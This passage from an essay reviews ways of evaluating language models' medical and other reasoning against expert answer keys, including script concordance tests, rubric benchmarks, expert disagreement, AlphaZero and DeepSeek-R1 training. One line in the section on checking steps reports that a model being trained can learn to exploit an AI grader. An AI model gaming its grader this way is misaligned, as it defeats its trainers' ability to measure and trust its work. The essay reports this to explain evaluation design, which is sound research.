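| Panel judgments | Ratings or diagnoses, sometimes after a discussion | The experts do judge the case, but few or none of their steps survive |
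| Published case discussions | A talk or article that works toward a diagnosis | A prepared performance for colleagues |
| Written rationales | Steps that lead to the answer | Often composed with the answer already known |
| Rubrics for documented reasoning | A list of what good written reasoning should contain | Not a record of anyone's thinking |

These are explanations written or given for colleagues or readers, which makes them level 3 reports in Ericsson and Simon's terms rather than think-alouds. An evaluator can still use a polished explanation to judge whether a model reasons well, as long as the explanation is correct, includes the steps that matter and leaves room for other good answers. In practice, all three conditions are hard to meet.

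### Partial credit for a minority view

A script concordance test measures how new information changes someone's judgment of a case. (A "script" is a doctor's mental outline of how an illness usually goes.) Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend it for ambiguous situations. Here is an invented question:

> A 70-year-old has a cough and a fever, and you suspect pneumonia. You then learn that the chest X-ray is clear. Is pneumonia now much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), no more or less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

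The question has no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers it first, and their answers determine the credit:

credit = panelists who chose this answer / panelists who chose the most common answer

Suppose ten panelists split 6, 3 and 1.

| Answer | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| −2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

Under this key, six of the ten panelists would get full credit, three would get half and one would get a sixth, for an average of 77 percent. Only someone who always sides with the majority scores 100 percent, so a perfect score would show that a model agrees with the majority more often than the experts do, but not that it is more skilled than they are.

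Scores on the test do rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave the test to 155 people and trimmed it from 90 questions to 70. Students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2 and specialists 76.7.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 script concordance questions from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the scores.

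| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 63.9% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | Spring 2025 | 52.1% |

McCoy and colleagues compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors responsible for patients). The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

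An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested only four models. It reported as a surprise that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. But o3, which is also a reasoning model, ranked first.

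The models also chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which McCoy and colleagues call overconfidence. Some of this overconfidence may be an artifact of the scoring. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* that extreme answers earn less credit on average. In an earlier test they reanalyzed, people could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing the extremes, and someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the people who used the scale properly.

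In the X-ray example, a model that answers −2 may hold the same opinion as a panelist who answers −1 but use the word "much" more freely. One way to check is to merge the two answers. Nine of the ten panelists then agree, and the model gets full credit. But a model that changes its mind when the new information is irrelevant would still be wrong after merging, and McCoy and colleagues also found this kind of error.

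Lineberry and colleagues also object that the formula makes the key inconsistent. If five panelists answered −1 and five answered +1, a test-taker would get full credit for either of these contradictory answers and none for the 0 between them. They advise against this way of scoring altogether. Even with better scoring, a script concordance test would measure only how far a model's opinion moved, which can be the right distance even when the model's reasoning is bad.

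### Rationales written with the answer in hand

To grade a model's reasoning, evaluators need an answer key that contains reasoning steps. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called MedThink-Bench. It has 500 difficult questions from public datasets, and ten medical experts agreed on a step-by-step rationale for each. A language model then checks how many of the experts' steps appear in another model's explanation.

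The judge agreed with human experts much more closely when it had the rationales. With them, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at .68 to .87, depending on the model under test. Without them, the correlations were .01 to .27, and the judge scored almost everything highly. It gave the 12 models average scores of 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts gave them 0.45 to 0.76. The judge also has to be reasonably capable. When ten models judged the same set of explanations, the seven larger ones gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while the three small ones gave 0.70 to 0.89.

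This is good evidence that a model can apply an expert's rationale much as an expert would, in about a twelfth of the time, but not that the rationale is right. The difference matters in one of Zhou and colleagues' own examples, in which a man develops pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. The question is which bacterium probably caused it. The official answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and scored two out of three for its reasoning.

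| Experts' step | Llama-3.3-70B's explanation |
|---|---|
| The blood count and the fever suggest a bacterial infection | Included, with the white cell count described as "slightly elevated" |
| New symptoms a week after admission suggest that he caught the pneumonia in hospital | Included |
| *S. aureus* is the most common cause in early-onset cases without a ventilator | Missing |

Zhou and colleagues present this as a strength of the method because the model gets credit for the part it did well. But the white cell count was 8,900, which is normal for an adult, so the model seems to have earned a point for a step that contained a false statement.

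The experts' third step also has a problem. Doctors usually call hospital-acquired pneumonia "early-onset" only if it begins within about four days of admission, and this patient had been in the hospital for a week. The experts wrote the rationale knowing the official answer, which came with the question. We can't tell from the text whether this caused the mistake, but hindsight makes such mistakes easy because people are less likely to question a step that leads to the right answer.

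Hindsight can also make a correct rationale misleading. Suppose the accountant writes up her audit after the manager has confessed. She will probably start with the consecutive invoice numbers and leave out the ten minutes she spent considering innocent explanations. A model working on the same file without the confession should consider innocent explanations, but a judge using her write-up as the key would find none there. Researchers could measure the effect by having some experts write their rationales before they learn the answer and others afterwards.

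### Marks for showing the work

Medical teachers have long graded how well trainees explain their reasoning in patients' notes. One of their tools is R-IDEA, a ten-point scale that covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one, and the discussion of the alternatives. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used it to compare OpenAI's o1-preview with doctors on 20 teaching cases.

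| | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

Two doctors graded o1-preview's answers and gave the same score in 79 of the 80 cases, so the result doesn't depend on one generous grader. It shows that o1-preview wrote excellent notes, but it's less clear that the model reasoned better than the attending physicians, because a doctor who recognizes an illness at once may not write down the alternatives. On the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in each first list of possibilities. The median for o1-preview was 92 percent, not significantly higher than for the attending physicians or the residents. With fewer than 20 responses per group, the comparison could have missed a real difference, but the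 very large gap in R-IDEA scores apparently didn't extend to this measure.

The blogger allenlimd objects, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that five of the six experiments in the article by Brodeur and colleagues took the doctors' scores from earlier publications, with different cases and different graders. The R-IDEA experiment used the same 20 cases, so the objection there applies only to the graders. The sixth experiment avoids the objection because o1 and two attending physicians diagnosed the same 76 emergency patients, and the graders could hardly ever tell which diagnoses came from the model. At the first assessment, o1 was right or very close in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two doctors. The graders were scoring diagnoses, so better note-writing doesn't explain the model's advantage in this experiment.

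Models can score much worse against a different answer key. Also in April 2026, Medical Economics reported on a study of 21 models by researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Given all the information, the models reached the right final diagnosis over 90 percent of the time, but they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses over 80 percent of the time. Brodeur and colleagues had used different cases and checked whether the list included the correct diagnosis, which o1-preview's list did in 78 percent of cases. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a list can include the right illness and still omit others that a doctor should consider.

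Rubrics written for a particular case can be more detailed. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues had doctors break good answers into thousands of separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or textbook. This improves on a bare checklist because anyone who disputes a mark can look up the passage.

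On 365 cases from real laboratory reports, ten models earned on average 77 percent of the points for spotting the relevant information, 17 percent for matching it to medical evidence and 37 percent for applying that evidence. The matching score was lower than the applying score because the matching points required citing a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompts never asked for one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reach a correct conclusion about the patient and still lose these points.

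Longer answers also scored higher. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more or less detail, each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a gain of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting scores for length moved Kimi-K3 from fourth place to second on one part of the test. The same bias would presumably affect scores for people's answers. Advanced medical students tend to write longer explanations than experienced doctors, so they might score higher.

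### Cases performed for colleagues

The most famous expert references in medicine are the clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. An expert receives the description of a difficult case and reasons toward a diagnosis in front of an audience, traditionally without knowing the answer, which avoids the worst of the hindsight problem. But Buckley, Conci and colleagues point out in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) that the cases are highly curated and demonstrate an idealized process rather than real-life diagnosis. The expert also has time to prepare, and knows that the case was unusual enough to present.

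A model can imitate this kind of performance very well. Buckley and colleagues built a system called Dr. CaBot, which looks up two similar past cases as examples, searches the medical literature and writes its own discussion. Five doctors read 62 discussions of 31 cases, half by the system and half by the original experts, and identified the source correctly only 26 percent of the time. One doctor praised the "human speech patterns" in a discussion by Dr. CaBot and found "AI speech patterns" in the one by the human expert.

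The doctors were right 26 percent of the time, well below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that they noticed a difference between the model's text and the experts' and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they expected the more polished text to be human. Buckley and colleagues conclude instead that the doctors couldn't distinguish the two. Either way, an evaluator can't treat a resemblance to these discussions as a sign that a model thinks like the experts who gave them.

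*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) used 50 of the conference cases to test whether models reuse diagnostic schemas, as experienced doctors are thought to do. A schema is a mental framework for a type of case, including what to look for and how to tell the likely illnesses apart. If a model had such schemas, its traces for two similar cases should be more alike than its traces for two unrelated ones.

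Patel collected 750 traces from five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had GPT-5.4 turn each trace into a graph of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. On a scale where identical graphs score 1, graph similarity averaged 0.475 for pairs of similar cases and 0.472 for pairs of dissimilar cases. Models of this generation solve 60 to 70 percent of such cases. Graphs from two models that both diagnosed a case correctly were also hardly more alike (0.488) than graphs from two models that both got it wrong (0.484).

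The models diagnosed well without any stable schema that Patel could detect, but the measure may have been too coarse to find one. Nearly 90 percent of the similarity score came from the general form of the graphs, such as findings that support diagnoses, which almost all the traces share. When Patel compared only the medical content, similar cases did overlap slightly more, but the overlap was tiny. That measure was also unreliable, since two graphs of the same trace scored only 0.43 for content.

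Patel contrasts the models with the consistency of experts but did not record any experts. Conference cases are chosen for being unusual, so a kidney specialist's discussions of two kidney cases might also have little in common.

### What the rubrics don't measure

In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available tools in October and found none that covers clinical reasoning as a whole. The tools are best at assessing how a model sums up a patient's problem and weighs possible diagnoses. R-IDEA assesses these skills, but Jiang and colleagues note that it measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and that nobody has yet established its reliability for model-written text.

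Real patients' records grow over months, and existing tools handle such records poorly. One benchmark tests whether a model gets events in the right order, but not whether it accounts for a later result replacing an earlier one, as when a biopsy rules out a suspected cancer. No rubric covers how uncertainty should change as the records accumulate. Jiang and colleagues found 217 pairs of short cases, all about mothers and children, that test whether a model changes its diagnosis when a decisive detail changes.

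Jiang and colleagues consider faithfulness the weakest area. They found one clinical study that tested it, in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of a model's reasoning one at a time. Only about 10 percent of the deletions changed the answer. Some of the other steps may still have mattered, because a model can often recover a deleted step from the surrounding text. Jiang and colleagues may also have missed other studies, because they had only one person screen the literature and kept no complete record of their searches.

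### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree about how good a piece of reasoning is. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it for 300 patients at a South African hospital. The pairs also scored one answer from a model for each patient. When a second panel rescored 30 of these answers, its scores agreed only weakly with those of the pairs (kappa was 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.31 for the reasoning). The second panel hadn't seen the patients' records, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

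Detailed criteria help experts agree, but not on everything. In Zhao and colleagues' study, individual doctors' kappas were between 0.64 and 0.81 on whether an answer matched the case to the right evidence, but between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether it applied the evidence properly. The doctors agreed least on this second criterion, which is one of those that most resemble reasoning. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), pairs of experts gave the same mark on 69 to 78 percent of items, depending on item type, and an automated judge agreed with the experts about as often. The judge is therefore a fair substitute for one of the experts, but using it would carry over their disagreements.

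An evaluator has to turn such disagreements into a score. The example below applies three scoring rules to the ten panelists from the X-ray question.

| Rule | Credit for the answer of the six | Credit for the answer of the three | Credit for the answer of the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority's answer counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Script concordance | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Any panelist's answer counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

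Under the first rule, four of the ten experienced doctors are wrong, and under the last, a model gets full marks for repeating one panelist's mistake. Bassett's specialists and Zhou's experts discussed each case until they agreed. This produces a clear answer key but hides how much they disagreed at first. It would be better to keep the individual answers and ask the dissenters for their reasons, because a doctor who noticed something the others missed should count for more than one who misread the question.

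Bassett and colleagues did something close to this when they asked their most senior specialists to decide the 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most. Measured against the senior diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, although the difference was statistically convincing for only two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The senior specialists could see both sides' diagnoses, so their judgments weren't independent, and cases picked for extreme disagreement can't show how often panels are wrong in general. Still, the original scoring had evidently marked some of the models' correct diagnoses as wrong.

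The same study shows how a score for reasoning can become a second score for the answer. A jury of three language models did most of the grading, and its scores for diagnosis and for reasoning correlated at .85. Bassett and colleagues argue that this correlation rules out superficial pattern matching. But they also report that the jury had neither the patient's record nor the panel's reasoning, so it had little basis for scoring an explanation except whether it reached the right diagnosis.

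Some disagreement may also come from a loose definition of "expert." *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, drew on 135 doctors, 80 of whom were residents. Residents may be good at spelling out basic steps, but their judgment is probably less reliable in unusual cases.

### Good reasoning that isn't in the key

Experts can agree completely and still write an answer key that is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model may have received no credit for relying on international guidance equivalent to the Chinese guidelines in their rubrics. In the pneumonia question, a model could reasonably reach *S. aureus* by ruling out the other four bacteria one at a time, but this could miss two of the experts' three steps.

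Jiang and colleagues propose dividing an answer key into required, optional and prohibited items, and capping the score of any answer that omits something critical to safety. They cite a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models satisfied 80 to 90 percent of the low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the critical ones, a gap that would have been hidden by a simple count of criteria.

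It is hard to decide which steps the key should require, because people who have just written down their own reasoning tend to think every step is essential. A practical test is to have other experts solve the same cases without seeing the key, then grade their answers along with the models'. If doctors who make the right diagnosis regularly leave out a step, it is either optional or too obvious to mention, and a model shouldn't have to state it either. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of doctors' scores as a limitation of their study. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether 17 percent for matching evidence is a poor result or roughly what a good doctor would get.

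## Should a model lose marks for reasoning unlike an expert?

A model that reaches the right diagnosis shouldn't lose marks just because its reasoning differs from the answer key, though there is some truth in the arguments for deducting them. Doctors can check a familiar argument more easily than a strange one. A strange argument may also mean that the model took a shortcut and got lucky, and a model that reasons like an expert may cope better with new cases.

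### What a familiar route is good for

An expert's reasoning helps a grader. The automated judge in the MedThink-Bench study was much more discerning with the experts' rationales than without them. But a grader that finds the expected step may stop checking carefully. This apparently happened when the judge gave credit for a false statement about a patient's white cell count.

An evaluator can require readable steps without requiring the steps an expert would take. Some traces are hard to check because of how they are written, regardless of how they reach the answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek addressed this by rewarding its next model for the share of words in the right language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

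Resemblance to expert reasoning is also a crude test for shortcuts. Suppose a model gets 100 audits right, 90 by sound reasoning and ten by shortcuts, and the accountant finds 27 of the sound traces and eight of the shortcuts unfamiliar. Taking marks off for unfamiliar reasoning would penalize 27 sound traces along with the eight shortcuts, and miss the two shortcuts that looked familiar. These numbers are invented, but something similar will happen whenever sound reasoning is much more common than shortcuts. Unfamiliar reasoning is still a good reason to read a trace more closely, since 23 percent of the unfamiliar traces in this example are shortcuts, compared with 10 percent of all traces.

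The most important claim is that expert-like reasoning predicts performance on new cases, and the closest available evidence gives it little support. The tiny model that copied DeepSeek-R1's mix of steps still solved far fewer problems, and in Patel's study, the traces behind correct diagnoses were hardly more alike than those behind wrong ones. But neither study compared models with experts. A direct test would be to take models that do equally well on one set of cases, measure how closely each model's reasoning resembles that of experts, and check whether the models that reason more like experts do better when the details change.

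### Formulas against clinicians

The expert's way of reasoning may also not be the best one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 paroled offenders in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offenses, favored success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

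In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical methods and found that the statistical methods did at least as well. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight, although in most of the studies they had more information than the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent.

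A grader who wanted reasoning that resembled a psychiatrist's would have failed Burgess's method of counting 21 facts, even though it was the better method. Experts still contributed to it, because Burgess counted facts that expert opinion considered relevant. Grove and Meehl suspect that many of the clinicians' disagreements with formulas come from weighting facts wrongly and inconsistently. An evaluator could therefore reasonably ask experts which facts a model should consider, and use outcomes to decide how much each fact should count.

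Meehl also described a case where following the formula would be a mistake. A formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Clinicians like this example because it seems to justify overruling formulas. Grove and Meehl reply that if clinicians' exceptions were usually right, clinicians would predict better than the formulas overall, and they don't. Grove and Meehl also concede that inconsistent judgments in other cases could hide the benefit of good exceptions, and say they know of no study that has looked into this.

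Meehl's result applies only to some kinds of expert work. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that it requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and success measured on average. Predicting parole fits these conditions, but planning treatment for a patient with several illnesses fits them much less well. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model may also weigh the same facts differently on two attempts, so it doesn't automatically share the formula's advantage.

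### Moves that champions missed

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has found ideas that even world champions overlook. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

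Each grandmaster chose moves in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Before the lessons, the champions agreed with AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles, so an answer key based on their moves would have marked AlphaZero wrong on the other 39. (The researchers had looked for positions with unusual ideas, so the disagreement in ordinary positions is presumably much smaller.)

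In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour weakens the protection around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. With the pawn on its original square, White would be losing after the same sacrifice.

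After the lessons, the four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero on 24 of 51 puzzles, which suggests that experts can learn to recognize good ideas they would not have thought of themselves. The evidence is thin, though. No grandmasters studied other AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the four may have learned only to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Results that uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

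AlphaZero's chess also has a lot in common with human chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and what its network represents, although the network was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another model that plays at grandmaster level and detected human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones. A strong player can apparently share many human ideas and still depart from them when choosing a move.

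### Starting without human examples

Rewarding a model for imitating experts might stop it from finding any good ideas the experts miss. DeepSeek made this argument about training. It suspected that human reasoning patterns limit what a model explores, and noted that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. It therefore trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the required format, without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

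DeepSeek first trained the later R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then added rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems that models at different stages got right.

| Test | R1-Zero (rewards only) | Human-like examples only | Examples, then rewards | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
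| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The model that scored much lower in math after training on the examples had not yet trained with rewards, so it is fairer to compare R1-Zero with the model that had both kinds of training. That model scored lower than R1-Zero in math and science but higher in programming, which is mixed support for DeepSeek's argument. DeepSeek also rewarded it for keeping to one language, so the examples may not explain all of the differences.

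R1-Zero was also subject to human influence. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books that included a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training probably included many reasoning traces. The comparison is therefore between models trained on more and less human reasoning, and can't show what a model would do without any.

### Judging experiments by their results

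An evaluator who can measure results doesn't have to consider whether a model reasons like an expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent.

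The main score compares how much compute two attempts need to reach the same result. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempt on each task. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 earned its efficiency score by getting good results quickly, and the score would have been the same if no expert had considered the experiments it ran.

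In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It would be fair to take marks off for this even if experts never repeated runs either, because a gain smaller than the random variation may not be a gain at all.

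Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. TasteVal scores the whole attempt rather than each decision, so its scores don't show whether this habit is bad or efficient. Overall, Fable 5.1 did about as well as the experts or somewhat better (1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81).

Scoring by results works only when results arrive quickly and are easy to measure, as they were in these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also ran each model six times per task to average out luck. A hospital can't treat the same patient repeatedly to find out whose reasoning works best.

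Anthropic took the opposite approach in TASTE, a similarly named test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The test scores models on how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two proposals is better. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, but still estimates that a human researcher would match the test's 92 labels only 77 percent of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

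### Valid steps and familiar steps

An evaluator who can't wait for results can still check whether each step is correct and follows from what came before. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, accepts any step that follows from the earlier ones, even one that no mathematician would have thought of. Puduppully and colleagues' program for checking word problems didn't need a human solution either.

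A step check can accidentally become a test of resemblance if the grader has only one solution to compare with. For example, a grader who used the strict graph distance from the Game of 24 could penalize an original solution more than a failed one.

If another AI model grades the steps, the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader. DeepSeek had found this happening, so it did not use AI models to grade steps or final answers when it trained R1-Zero to reason. An exact check avoids much of this problem, but is possible only where somebody can write down the rules.

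Outside mathematics, evaluators usually need experts to judge whether a step is valid, and experts often disagree. But checking a model's argument for mistakes is a different task from providing the argument it should match. The grandmasters would have been poor templates for AlphaZero's moves, yet they could appreciate those moves after seeing them. Experts can still misjudge an unfamiliar idea, especially if they already have a good one of their own, as with the Einstellung effect.

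### One price, three traces

Suppose the shop now raises the price of a coat by 25 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent. The accountant imagines a price of 100, gets 125, takes off a fifth of that (25), and is back at 100. The price is the same as before. Here are three invented model traces. The first reasons as she does:

> Start with a price of 100. Adding 25 percent gives 125. Twenty percent of 125 is 20. Subtracting this leaves 105, so the final price is higher.

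The second uses fractions:

> A 25 percent rise multiplies the price by 5/4, and a 20 percent cut multiplies it by 4/5. Since 5/4 × 4/5 = 1, the final price is the same as the original.

The third uses a rule:

> The price goes up once and down once. A rise followed by a cut returns a price to where it started, so the final price is the same.

| Standard | Expert-like and wrong | Unlike and valid | Unlike and lucky |
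|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Kinds of step shared with the accountant | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Validity of the steps | One mistake in arithmetic | All valid | Depends on a false rule |
| Same method if the cut is 25 percent | Right, if the arithmetic is right | Right | Wrong |

Scoring by resemblance ranks the only trace with a wrong answer highest. The other two traces score the same on both resemblance and final answer, so adding those scores doesn't separate them, but checking the steps does. With step checking, the first trace can also get partial credit for a sound method with one slip, as it would from a math teacher, whether or not the accountant used that method.

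Changing the cut to 25 percent also separates the valid trace from the lucky one. The correct final price is then 93.75 percent of the original, but the third trace's rule still predicts no change. The expert-like method would work here, which gives some support to the idea that resemblance predicts performance on new cases, but the fractions would work just as well.

The step check has to cover more than arithmetic, though. A grader who looked only for miscalculations would catch the mistake in the first trace but miss the one in the third, which contains no calculations. To catch that one, the grader has to know that the third trace's rule is false or try it on another pair of percentages.
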